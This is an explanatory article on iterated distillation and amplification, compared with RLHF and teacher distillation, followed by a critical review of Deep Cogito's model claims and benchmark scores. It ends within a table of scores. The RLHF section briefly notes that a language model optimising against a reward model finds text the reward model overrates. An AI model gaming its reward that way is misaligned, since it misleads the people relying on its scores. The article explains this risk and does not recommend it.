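# Iterated distillation and amplification for language models, compared with human feedback and distillation from larger teachers

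## How the loop works, and how human feedback and teacher distillation work

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a large body of text to produce a base model, which can continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to make the model follow instructions, behave acceptably and reason through problems.

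Post-training methods differ mainly in where they get their targets, the examples or scores that mark some outputs as better than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people provide the targets by comparing answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In teacher distillation, another model, usually a larger one, provides the targets. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the model produces its own. It works longer on a question than it normally would and is then trained to give the resulting answer at once. The cycle then repeats with the improved model.

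### One round of the loop

Write M(k) for the model after k rounds. Then

M(k+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(k)))

Amplify(M(k)) is M(k) used in a slower way that takes more compute. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that make up the network, are the same as M(k)'s. Distill changes the weights so that the next model reproduces the output of the slower procedure using only the compute of an ordinary answer.

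Suppose M(0) is asked, "What is the sum of the digits of 47 × 38?" The product is 1,786, so the answer is 22. In this invented example, M(0) gives 22 only one time in five when it has to answer immediately. To amplify it, the trainer asks it to show its working and samples eight separate solutions. Five end in 22. Two contain a carrying error that gives 1,686, so they end in 21, and one has a product of 1,796 and ends in 23. The procedure keeps the most common answer, 22, without anyone looking up the correct one.

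That gives a training pair with the question as input and "22" as output, leaving out the working. The distillation step then adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(22 | question), the usual penalty for giving a target low probability. At a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 (in natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69. The updated model is M(1). A single pair would teach the model about only one product, so the trainer uses thousands of questions, hoping that M(1) also gets better at products outside the training set. In the second round, M(1) writes the working. If its solutions are now right more than five times in eight, the vote becomes more reliable and can supply usable targets for harder questions.

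If five of the eight solutions had dropped the same carry, the training pair would have been the question and "21", and distillation would have taught the model that error just as efficiently. The loop improves the model only if the selection step is right more often than the model's direct answer.

Two quantities set the pace. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, identified them for expert iteration, a closely related loop for board games: how far the amplified system outperforms the model, and how closely the newly trained model approaches the amplified system. With S for the score on some test, the gain in one round is

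S(M(k+1)) − S(M(k)) = [S(Amplify(M(k))) − S(M(k))] − [S(Amplify(M(k))) − S(M(k+1))]

The first bracket is what amplification adds, and the second is what distillation loses. If a model scores 50% directly and 62% with amplification, and its successor scores 58% directly, then amplification added twelve points and distillation lost four, for a net gain of eight. The loop stalls when the two brackets are equal, which can happen because extra computation stops helping or because the network cannot learn what that computation produces.

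The notation doesn't show which weights each round starts from. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) notes that STaR and ReST-EM, two earlier methods of training a model on its own filtered solutions, return to the base model each round and retrain it on the accumulated data. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the weights carry over from round to round, and the model that supplies the targets is a running average of the student's recent weights. Because of the averaging, only improvements that persist over many training steps reach the next round's targets. This loop also writes its own problems and checks its own data, so a better model improves the problems and checks as well as the answers, but errors can also spread through all three.

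### Ways to amplify and ways to distil

The simplest form of amplification is longer reasoning. The model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This lets it use results from earlier steps that it could not have computed in a single pass through the network.

Drawing several answers and taking the most frequent one, as in the example, is called self-consistency or majority voting. If five samples are each independently right with probability 0.6, and all wrong samples give the same answer, the majority is right with probability 0.68. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability only 0.32, so voting makes a weak model worse. In practice, wrong answers often differ, which makes voting more accurate than this calculation suggests, but samples from one model also often share a mistake, which makes it less accurate.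 *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that voting fails on hard problems, where attempts disagree and the most common answer is often wrong.

A model can also score its own answers and keep the best. This method can be used for essays or advice, where voting doesn't work because no two samples match word for word. However, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model that judges its own answers may amplify its systematic biases.

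A check can use evidence from outside the model, such as the result of running a piece of code, or it can be a second reading by the same model, which only adds another opinion. Deep Cogito mentions "answer verification" among its amplification techniques but doesn't specify which kind it means. In revision, the model criticises a draft and rewrites it, perhaps many times. In Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic published in 2022, the model draws a principle from a written list, revises its answer to comply, and repeats the process. The trainer keeps the last version as the training target.

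The remaining route is to split a question into subquestions, answer those, and combine the results. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tracks the accuracy of training labels made this way as the problems grow from round to round. In a grid-navigation task, 99.1% of the composed labels were correct in round 1 and 93.8% in round 12, while every label the model produced directly was wrong. On command-line (Bash) tasks, the accuracy of the composed labels fell from 90.6% to 80.6% over three rounds, and that of the direct labels fell from 7.9% to 0.5%. The approach was fragile in long addition. With a filter on the labels, accuracy stayed above 96% in every round, but without one it fell from 38.0% to 3.2%. Adding each block of digits was easy, but errors arose in combining the blocks, and longer sums have more places where a carry must cross from one block to the next.

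In Chen and colleagues' method, the model writes simpler problems related to a hard one and keeps those it solves consistently. It then uses their worked solutions, with the final answers removed, as extra context when it produces training targets for the original problem.

Distillation has fewer variants. The most common is supervised fine-tuning on the selected outputs, which applies the penalty from the worked example to every token of the chosen text. The result depends heavily on whether that text includes the reasoning. A model trained on full solutions gets better at writing solutions, but it still has to write them. If it is trained on the bare answers, it has to do internally what previously took hundreds of written tokens. This is harder to learn, and it is closer to the literal meaning of "distillation" in IDA. In the other variant, the student learns the full probability distribution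 over next tokens that the amplified system assigns at each position, rather than imitating one chosen text. This technique comes from teacher distillation, and its formulas appear below.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF uses preference data, which Lambert describes as a proxy for the missing formula.

The pipeline usually starts with instruction tuning. People (or, increasingly, other models) write good responses to a range of prompts, and developers fine-tune the base model on them. The tuned model then writes two responses to each of many new prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Comparisons are easier to collect than grades because two raters may agree that one answer is better but disagree about whether it deserves a six or an eight.

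Next, developers train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). The standard recipe, which ApXML's *reward model training objectives* sets out, borrows the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response y⁺ to response y⁻ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

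Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability over all the comparisons:

Loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the reward model scores the preferred response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, it assigns probability 0.82 to the rater's choice, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.70. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

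The last stage is reinforcement learning. As the publisher Manning summarises the loop, the language model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty discourages drift from a frozen reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from the first stage. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference, the objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours text that π₀ would rarely write. The constant β sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses and can be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones. A language model free to chase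 the score will find text that the reward model overrates.

This objective has an exact solution, which is useful for seeing what RLHF does to a model:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. With β = 0.1, if one response scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of e², about 7.4. A response with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero however high its reward. Training only approaches this solution, by sampling responses and raising the probability of those that score better than expected.

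Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The reward might be 1 if the final number matches the known answer, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 3*, from a course based on Lambert's textbook, the algorithms are the same and only the source of reward differs. Developers use RLVR to train models that reason at length about mathematics and code. It overlaps heavily with some versions of IDA. For example, sampling many solutions, keeping those that match the answer key and fine-tuning on them is both a crude form of RLVR and a round of amplification and distillation.

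Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement for RLHF costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore have models do some or all of the comparing, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements have high noise and low bias, and model judgements the reverse. Bias is worse in a loop, because noise tends to average out over many examples and bias does not. Lambert also reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so model judgements have not replaced it.

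### Distillation from a teacher

In teacher distillation a student model learns from the outputs of a separate, usually larger, teacher. Let c be the prompt plus the response so far, q(a | c) the probability that the teacher gives to next token a, and p(a | c) the student's. The classical loss at that position is the cross-entropy

Loss(c) = −Σ q(a | c) · log p(a | c)

summed over every token a in the vocabulary. A teacher that continues "The capital of Australia is" with 0.90 on Canberra and 0.07 on Sydney passes on more than the right word: the student also learns which mistake is the plausible one. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split this loss into the teacher's own entropy, which the student cannot affect, and the divergence KL(q ‖ p). Minimising the loss therefore means bringing the student's distribution towards the teacher's.

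Many developers can't see the teacher's probabilities because they use the teacher through a paid interface that returns only text. Instead, they have the teacher write whole responses and fine-tune the student on those. This is called sequence-level distillation, and its loss is −log p(response | prompt). It is the same operation as fine-tuning on selected outputs in IDA, except that the teacher writes the text.

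Both versions normally train the student on prefixes from the teacher or a reference text. This training is off-policy, meaning that the prefixes don't come from the student's own policy, its rule for choosing the next token. In use, the student continues from its own prefixes, including any mistakes, and may reach contexts it wasn't trained on. In imitation learning, if a learner errs at a rate ε on the teacher's path, its total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT². Training on the learner's own path can reduce that to εT, provided that the teacher can recover from the learner's mistakes. Lambert treats the bound as an analogy for language models, because its assumptions about discrete right and wrong actions don't fit them well.

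On-policy distillation acts on the idea. The student writes the response, and the teacher, reading along, supplies target probabilities for each token. A common objective is to minimise

E[Σ KL(p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))]

where the sum runs over the positions in a response that the student itself wrote. The order of p and q has changed. The earlier form, forward KL, punishes the student for neglecting anything the teacher considers likely, so a small student that cannot match everything spreads itself out. The reversed form punishes it for writing things that the teacher considers unlikely, so it tends to settle on a part of the teacher's range that it can reproduce.

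Many implementations turn this into a reward for every token, equal to log q − log p for the token the student chose. If the teacher gives that token 0.6 and the student gave it 0.2, the reward is +1.10. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the reward is −2.30. RLVR, by comparison, gives a single number for a solution of several thousand tokens. But Song and Zheng point out that lowering the probability of a bad token does not identify a good replacement, and that even a capable teacher can mislead when it continues from a prefix that already contains mistakes. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose developers have used recent forms of teacher–student distillation.

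Self-distillation uses the same model, with identical weights, as both teacher and student. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) writes the teacher as π(· | x, c) and the student as π(· | x), where c is additional context that only the teacher sees. The student learns to behave as it would if it had seen c. Whether this is part of IDA depends on c. If the model produced c by working longer, self-distillation is the distillation half of the loop. But c is usually a verified solution, as *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) observes. In that case, the teacher's advantage comes mostly from being given the right answer rather than from extra computation.

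### Four kinds of human input

Descriptions of IDA and related methods often say that they work "without human labels", or something similar. The phrase is ambiguous because people contribute to post-training in at least four ways, and a method can omit one while relying heavily on another. People write demonstrations, which the model imitates. They give preference ratings, as in RLHF. They supply answer keys, meaning correct answers, worked solutions or tests used to score or filter the model's outputs. They also write principles, such as a constitution, a marking rubric or a few lines of instruction to a model acting as judge.

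| Method | Demonstrations | Preference ratings | Answer keys | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Usually, for instruction tuning | Yes | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Usually, for instruction tuning | Largely replaced by a model's judgements | No | Usually |
| RLVR | Optional | No | Yes, or automatic tests | No |
| Teacher distillation | Only through the teacher | Only through the teacher | Optional, as a filter | Only through the teacher |
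| On-policy self-distillation, usual form | Sometimes, as the teacher's extra context | No | Yes, as the teacher's extra context | No |
| IDA with an answer-key filter | Few or none | No | Yes | No |
| IDA with majority voting | Few or none | No | No | No |
| IDA with self-scoring or self-critique | Few or none | No | No | Usually |
| Iterated amplification as proposed in 2018 | Yes, of splitting questions and combining answers | No | Only for elementary facts | No |

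The entries describe typical recipes, but authors differ on which outside information a method may use. *SIMIT* (2026), on models that read images, uses "label-free" to exclude correct answers, verifiable rewards and human preferences, but its method practises on the same test questions it aims to improve on, with the answers withheld. *GUARD* (2026), on self-improving agents, uses "reference-free" to exclude reference answers, test cases, hidden verifiers and official rubrics from the loop, but permits criterion-by-criterion judgements from a language model. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the model invents programming problems and an interpreter computes the outputs, which gives the model a steady external source of correct answers without human labelling.

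The comparison in the table also depends on the starting model. If that model has already been trained with RLHF, a vote among its samples indirectly uses the human ratings from that training. All of these methods also start from models pretrained on human text. To interpret a result obtained "without human labels", readers therefore need to know how the model was trained before the loop began and what filtered its outputs during the loop.

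### One name, two proposals

The idea comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, who described "iterated capability amplification" in an October 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. A weak policy is used repeatedly within a larger process that makes better decisions, and the policy is then trained to reach those decisions directly. Christiano modeled this on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned to predict the results of its own search. Anthony and colleagues had arrived at nearly the same loop that year, with a tree search as the "expert" and a neural network as the "apprentice" that imitates it. Christiano's essay collection on the scheme, *Iterated Amplification*, includes an essay titled "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" and presents the scheme as an outline into which researchers can substitute different algorithms.

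The fullest technical statement is by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In their version the amplified system contains a person. With H for the human and X for the model, a round is

X(k+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, X(k)))

A person, H, receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and passes it to a copy of X, the model being trained. After several exchanges, H answers the original question. A second model learns to imitate H, since a person could not do this millions of times, and X trains on the resulting questions and answers. At first X is useless, so H can answer only questions that are easy without help. X learns those answers and becomes a slightly better assistant, which lets H answer slightly harder questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending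 a computer network. A person who cannot judge the whole defence can still divide it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and interactions between the two, and can judge whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

The proposal relies on the human, H, to supply the goal. In expert iteration, the goal comes from outside, because the rules of the game determine who wins. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks such as designing a transit system, where no such rule exists and a human cannot reliably grade the result. They proposed that the goal is implicit in how H divides the question and weighs the partial answers, for example cost against convenience, and that X would learn the goal along with the skill. They offered this as a safety technique, arguing that a model trained this way would continue to act as H intends.

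Recent versions for language models largely drop H from the formula. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes amplification as subroutines that use more computation, such as chain of thought or sampling several responses, and gives no person a role in directing them. People are still involved in some of the work, as the costs listed in Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) include "synthetic and human data generation". But in this version a good answer is defined by a vote, a checker or the model's own judgement, rather than by a person breaking the question into parts.

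The term "iterated distillation and amplification" covers two different claims. The 2018 claim is that people can supervise work too large for them to judge by judging smaller parts of it, and that the resulting model will share their aims. The recent claim is that a model can turn extra computation into lasting ability, and do so faster or further than human ratings or a larger teacher would allow. A language model that improves at mathematics by voting on its own answers supports the recent claim but not the older one, because the vote involves no human judgement. The 2018 experiments do not settle the older claim either, because they used a hand-written program in place of the person. Christiano and colleagues stated that their results do not indicate whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

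## Deep Cogito's claims and what outsiders have measured

Deep Cogito is a San Francisco start-up. Its chief executive, Drishan Arora, is a former Google engineer who told VentureBeat that he had led language modelling for Google's generative search product. The venture firm Benchmark led a $13 million seed round that closed in November 2024, according to a later VentureBeat article, and the company released its first models five months later.

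Deep Cogito made all of its released models by applying its own post-training to base models from Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. It published the resulting weights.

| Release | Date | Parameters (billions) | Starting models | Training as Deep Cogito describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 Preview | April 2025 | 3, 8, 14, 32, 70 | Llama and Qwen | IDA |
| v2 Preview | July 2025 | 70, 109, 405, 671 | Llama; DeepSeek for the 671B | IDA, with a training signal on the reasoning text for the 671B |
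| v2.1 | November 2025 | 671 | DeepSeek | Process supervision in the announcement, IDA on the model card |

LLM Reference's *Deep Cogito*, a catalogue entry last checked in June 2026, still gave v2.1 as the newest release.

### Four claims from April 2025

Deep Cogito argued that a small model distilled from a larger one inherits the larger one's limits, and that the largest models stay within the intellectual limits of the people who curate their data. It presented IDA as a way to overcome both limits. It claimed that IDA takes less time than RLHF or teacher distillation, scales better than either, can produce results beyond the overseer's ability, and works in every domain, including those where nobody can check answers automatically.

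The evidence for speed is that a small team developed the v1 models in about 75 days. Deep Cogito does not estimate how long the same team would have needed to train the same base models with RLHF or on a teacher's outputs. Teacher distillation can be fast once a teacher exists. In May 2025, for example, DeepSeek released an 8B student of its reasoning model R1 0528 alongside the model itself, according to *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), an article by Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests of language models.

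To show that IDA scales better than RLHF, a developer would have to plot how much each method improves a model as compute, data or rounds increase, and compare the slopes. Deep Cogito published no such plot for either method. It described itself as still early on the scaling curve, having used only a fraction of the compute that developers usually reserve for post-training. By that description, its claim in April 2025 was a forecast. The July release extended the approach from 70 to 671 billion parameters, which shows that it runs on very large models but not whether further rounds on a given model would keep improving it.

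The third claim, about overseers, rests on a comparison with two of Meta's models. Deep Cogito reports that its 70B model outperforms Llama 3.3 70B, which it describes as distilled from the 405B Llama 3, and Llama 4 Scout, which it describes as distilled from the two-trillion-parameter Llama 4 Behemoth. But these are both students. Beating another teacher's student does not show that a model has passed a teacher's limit, and for that the natural opponent would have been the 405B model. Even a win there would leave the claim half tested. In IDA the overseer is whatever picks the training targets, so the real test is whether the trained model comes to outperform its own selector. Deep Cogito does not disclose what its selector was. (Whether a teacher really caps its student is an empirical matter in its own right, and the direct comparisons with teacher distillation bear on it.)

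Deep Cogito's fourth claim, made in a footnote, is that the method is "not restricted to verifiable domains like coding and mathematics". This may well describe the training data accurately, but there is little evidence for it as a claim about results, because nearly all the tests with published scores have answer keys. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, MATH is a set of competition problems, and LiveBench is a regularly updated suite of questions chosen to have objective answers. The v2.1 announcement mentions better creativity and multi-turn conversation, but the metrics it lists are accuracy and, for a test of factual recall, a related score called F1. None of the three announcements gives evidence that the loop improves essays or advice.

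### The v1 scores

Deep Cogito published its v1 results as charts, and VentureBeat reported the main figures in text. All of these results come from the company's own testing. Cogito models answer directly in standard mode and write a chain of thought before answering in reasoning mode.

| Cogito model and mode | Test | Cogito | Rival | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, standard | MMLU | 65.4% | Llama 3.2 3B | 58.7% |
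| 3B, standard | HellaSwag (choosing the ending of an everyday passage) | 81.1% | Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% |
| 8B, standard | MMLU | 80.5% | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% |
| 70B, standard | MMLU | 91.7% | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% |
| 70B, standard | Aggregate score | 54.5% | Llama 4 Scout 109B | 53.3% |
| 8B, reasoning | MATH | 60.2% | R1 Distill 8B | 80.6% |
| 70B, reasoning | MATH | 83.3% | R1 Distill 70B | 89.0% |

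Deep Cogito's models beat Meta's small models by large margins. At 14B and 32B, they lead Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by only two or three points on aggregate scores. The 70B model leads Scout by 1.2 points, which is one of the two results Deep Cogito offered in support of its method.

The R1 Distill models are more relevant to the dispute over methods than the Llama models. DeepSeek made them by training Llama and Qwen models on text written by its much larger reasoning model R1, a plain case of teacher distillation. Comparing them with Cogito models of the same size therefore tests IDA against distillation from a larger teacher, and the results are mixed. Cogito 8B beat its R1-trained counterpart in nearly every category except MATH, where it lost by 20 points. Cogito 70B did better in general knowledge and multilingual mathematics but lost by almost six points on MATH.

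The losses may have more to do with the length of the reasoning chains than with IDA. Deep Cogito chose not to train for very long chains, arguing that users dislike waiting, that short chains are easier to distil back into the weights, and that a model trained with IDA should need fewer tokens anyway. R1's students learned from a teacher that reasons at length, which helps in competition mathematics. The wins may also have a cause other than IDA. R1's students may have done worse on general knowledge because DeepSeek trained them mainly to reason, and a different set of prompts might have closed the gap.

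On MMLU, switching from standard to reasoning mode raises the 3B model's score by 7.2 points (to 72.6%) and the 8B's by 2.6 (to 83.1%), but lowers the 70B's by 0.7 (to 91.0%). The 3B model's gain, which VentureBeat attributes to IDA, is better understood as the first bracket in the equation for one round, the amount that extra computation adds to the current model. That amount limits what a further round of longer reasoning could distil, but it does not measure how much earlier rounds contributed. The 70B model may show no gain because training had already moved everything useful from the reasoning into the direct answer, which would be a success for distillation, or because reasoning never helped a model of that size much on a test of recall. The difference between the two modes before the first round would show which explanation is right, but Deep Cogito did not publish it.

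Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions, can also inflate any score of this kind. Deep Cogito used string matching to remove the benchmarks' test sets from all its training data. This catches text that repeats a test item but misses reworded copies. For example, "A train covers 240 miles at 80 mph" and "travelling at 80 mph, a train goes 240 miles" pose the same problem but share no long string. Deep Cogito also could not filter the data that Meta and Alibaba had already used in pretraining. When a rival model has the same base, contamination from pretraining should raise both scores and partly cancel out in the comparison. But a training loop can add further contamination, because a model that has partly memorized a test question can write close variants of it when it generates practice data. Nothing indicates that this happened to the Cogito models, but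 a string filter could not have ruled it out.

One of Deep Cogito's most dramatic results is in tool calling, where a model has to produce a correctly formatted request to an outside program. Cogito 8B scored over 89% on every type of call, while Llama 3.1 8B scored between 35% and 54%. Llama 3.2 3B could not be tested because it has no built-in support for the format. To its credit, Deep Cogito explains in a footnote that the gap becomes much smaller if the tester describes the format in an ordinary prompt, and that most of the difference arises because Meta had not trained its models properly for tool calls. This caveat applies more widely than the company acknowledges, since any lead over a rival's finished model could come from something the rival neglected.

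### Why finished models cannot isolate the method

A difference in test scores between two finished models can have many causes besides the training method. In the headline comparison, Cogito 70B leads Llama 3.3 70B by 6.4 points on MMLU. The two developers used different prompts, data and amounts of compute, and Deep Cogito could tune its recipe in 2025 using research published after Meta designed its own. The lead reflects all these differences, so it is consistent with IDA being better than Meta's method, about as good, or even somewhat worse but applied to better data.

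The comparison with Llama 4 Scout is even looser. Cogito 70B has fewer parameters in total but uses more of them on each token. Scout has 109 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion at a time, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which only some parts of the network work on each token. Cogito is dense, so it uses all 70 billion on every token. The two models also had different pretraining, and any advantage from that can't be credited to post-training.

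Test conditions can also unintentionally favour one kind of model. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) reports a cap of 16,384 output tokens per model call on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The company doubled the cap for one Qwen model, which kept exceeding it and could not otherwise have been compared. Such a cap may lower the score of a model that reasons at length, even when its method would eventually reach the right answer, without affecting a model trained to reason briefly.

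To isolate the effect of IDA, a developer would train three copies of one base model on the same prompts with equal compute, one with IDA, one with RLHF and one on a larger teacher's outputs. A fourth copy would use the whole IDA compute budget in a single round. The developer would then score every copy under identical settings, and score the IDA copy after each round. Deep Cogito has published no ablation (a comparison that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same) and no curve of scores by round. It also doesn't say in its announcements how many rounds it ran. This is a serious omission because iteration is IDA's distinguishing feature. With a single round, IDA amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own selected outputs, an older and well-understood technique.

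Outsiders can't rerun the training to check Deep Cogito's claims about speed and scalability, so those claims are supported only by the company's own statements. The *Cogito* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database that grades how open AI models are, records a public code repository without training code, no information on the post-training data, and a blog post but no peer-reviewed paper. Many AI companies disclose as little, so the missing information isn't evidence that the method fails.

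Because Deep Cogito has not disclosed its data, it is also unclear whether the Cogito models are free of teacher distillation. The company says it generated synthetic data but does not name the models that wrote it. If some of it came from stronger models outside the loop, as is common in the industry, then the benchmark results partly reflect teacher distillation, the method that IDA is supposed to improve on.

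### Version 2: shorter reasoning and a small budget

With its July 2025 release, Deep Cogito shifted its emphasis from amplification to distillation. It argued that other developers had improved their models mainly by letting them search longer, with more and more reasoning tokens, and had done little to improve the models' "intelligence prior", the quality of their first guess about where a solution lies. It drew a comparison with AlphaGo, whose network trained on the results of its own search so that the next search started closer to the goal.

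Deep Cogito used two recipes to train the four v2 models. For the 70B, 109B and 405B models, it mainly aimed to improve the direct answers by distilling reasoning into them. This kind of distillation is harder because it leaves out the written working. In a footnote, the company says that ordinary distillation "without the chains of thought is not useful" and that it needed a different approach, which it does not explain. This is probably the most important detail missing from the three announcements for judging IDA as a method, since the obvious version of the distillation step fails by the company's own account.

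Deep Cogito designed the recipe for the 671B model to improve both modes. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a correct solution that takes 5,000 tokens gets the same reward as one that takes 500. Deep Cogito added a signal for the reasoning text to discourage what it calls "meandering". That description would fit procedures as different as scoring each step, setting a target probability for each token (as in on-policy distillation), and simply choosing shorter correct solutions as training text.

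Deep Cogito reported that its 671B model, in reasoning mode, beat the original DeepSeek R1 and matched R1 0528, the May 2025 update, with reasoning chains 60% shorter than the update's. In standard mode, the company reported, the model beat DeepSeek V3 and matched the later V3 0324. The company placed it a little behind OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. VentureBeat relayed an example in which a user asks whether a train at 80 mph can cover 240 miles in under two and a half hours. Cogito used fewer than 100 tokens to work out that the trip takes three hours, while R1 used more than 200.

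The 60% figure depends on which version of R1 is used for comparison. On the same set of tests, Artificial Analysis found that R1 0528 used 99 million tokens and the original R1 used 71 million. If that ratio also held on Deep Cogito's tests, reasoning chains 60% shorter than R1 0528's would be about 44% shorter than the original's. That is still a substantial reduction, but in the summary at the top of its announcement, Deep Cogito gives the 60% figure for "Deepseek R1" without specifying the version.

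Shorter chains at equal accuracy save users money and time. A successful loop should produce them if each round moves some of the reasoning into the weights. But a developer can also shorten chains in other ways, such as adding a length penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning, so shorter chains are consistent with the company's account but don't establish it.

Deep Cogito spent less than $3.5 million on post-training all eight of its model sizes, from 3B to 671B, including more than a thousand training experiments. VentureBeat compared this with the $100 million or more that OpenAI reportedly spent on some of its leading models, but the two sums cover different work. Meta and DeepSeek had already paid for pretraining Deep Cogito's base models, by far the most expensive stage for models of that period. A fairer comparison would be the cost of training the same base models with RLHF or teacher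 distillation, which the company does not give. The figure does show that a small company can afford to post-train models of this size to competitive scores, whatever mixture of methods it used.

Some of that budget went on human data, but Deep Cogito does not specify what kind, or how much of the training data came from people. The kind matters for the claim about overseers. A few thousand human-written examples to teach a format would hardly affect that claim, but human ratings used throughout the loop to select the targets would make this instance of IDA similar to RLHF.

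Deep Cogito found that a model it had trained only on text could reason about images, and its release showed the model comparing photographs of a mallard and a lion. The base model could already process images, and Deep Cogito's training to reason before answering carried over to them. The company called this transfer learning and noted that it had run no visual benchmarks. Someone who tested only the finished model might have credited the new training with the whole ability.

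Early commentary added little independent evidence. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, wrote that the release's contribution appeared to be distilling reasoning into the weights, but had not yet tried any of the models.

### Version 2.1 and the dispute over its base

Deep Cogito introduced v2.1 in November 2025 as "the best open-weight LLM by a US company". The announcement does not mention IDA. It attributes the model's short reasoning to "process supervision", which means training on the quality of intermediate steps as well as the final result. The model card for a compressed version, *cogito 671b v2.1 FP8*, still states that the company trains its models with IDA. Among resellers, OpenRouter's *Cogito v2.1 671B* describes the training as "self play with reinforcement learning", while Puter's *Cogito v2.1 671B* lists IDA together with reinforcement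 learning and self-play.

These descriptions are compatible, since process supervision could be the distillation half of a loop and reinforcement learning could be how the company applies that supervision. But together they make v2.1 a poor test of IDA. If reinforcement learning accounts for much of the model's performance, a high score is partly evidence for reinforcement learning.

The phrase "by a US company" drew objections because the model was built on a Chinese one. *The Decoder*, an AI news site, made the point in its headline, *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek*. Deep Cogito had disclosed this in a footnote saying it started from "the open-licensed Deepseek base model from November 2024". DeepSeek did not release DeepSeek-V3-Base until December, so *The Decoder* guessed that Deep Cogito meant an earlier model, R1-Lite.

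V3-Base is the more likely starting point for v2.1. The footnote compares that starting point to Cogito v2's, and the metadata on Deep Cogito's card for the v2 671B model lists DeepSeek-V3-Base. The European Open Source AI Index lists the same base for v2.1, although its entry wrongly describes Deep Cogito as "Snowflake, an AI platform provider". The footnote probably gives the wrong month.

Cogito v2.1 and DeepSeek's R1 0528 are post-trained versions of the same base model, which makes it easier to judge whether IDA works. *DeepSeek R1's update leads all open models* describes R1 0528 as a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, and Artificial Analysis reported that the update changed neither architecture nor pretraining and credited its gains to reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models therefore removes the largest of the confounding factors that make the v1 comparisons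 unreliable.

### Independent scores on a shared base

Artificial Analysis tested both Cogito v2.1 and DeepSeek R1 0528. Its Cogito v2.1 scores survive in copies on LLMBase, a comparison site. LLMBase's *Cogito v2.1 (Reasoning) vs Qwen3 Next 80B A3B (Reasoning)* credits all its benchmark figures to Artificial Analysis, and its *DeepSeek Models* page does the same for R1 0528. The site's labels are unreliable. For example, it explains LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, as "code review capability". But its numbers match Artificial Analysis' own where they can be checked. LLMBase gives R1 0528 an overall index score of 27.1, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives 27.

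| Test | Content | Cogito v2.1 | R1 0528 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 76.8% | 81.3% | −4.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 84.9% | 84.9% | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions in many fields | 11.0% | 14.9% | −3.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 72.7% | 76.0% | −3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 68.8% | 77.0% | −8.2 |
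| SciCode | Scientific programming | 41.0% | 40.3% | +0.7 |
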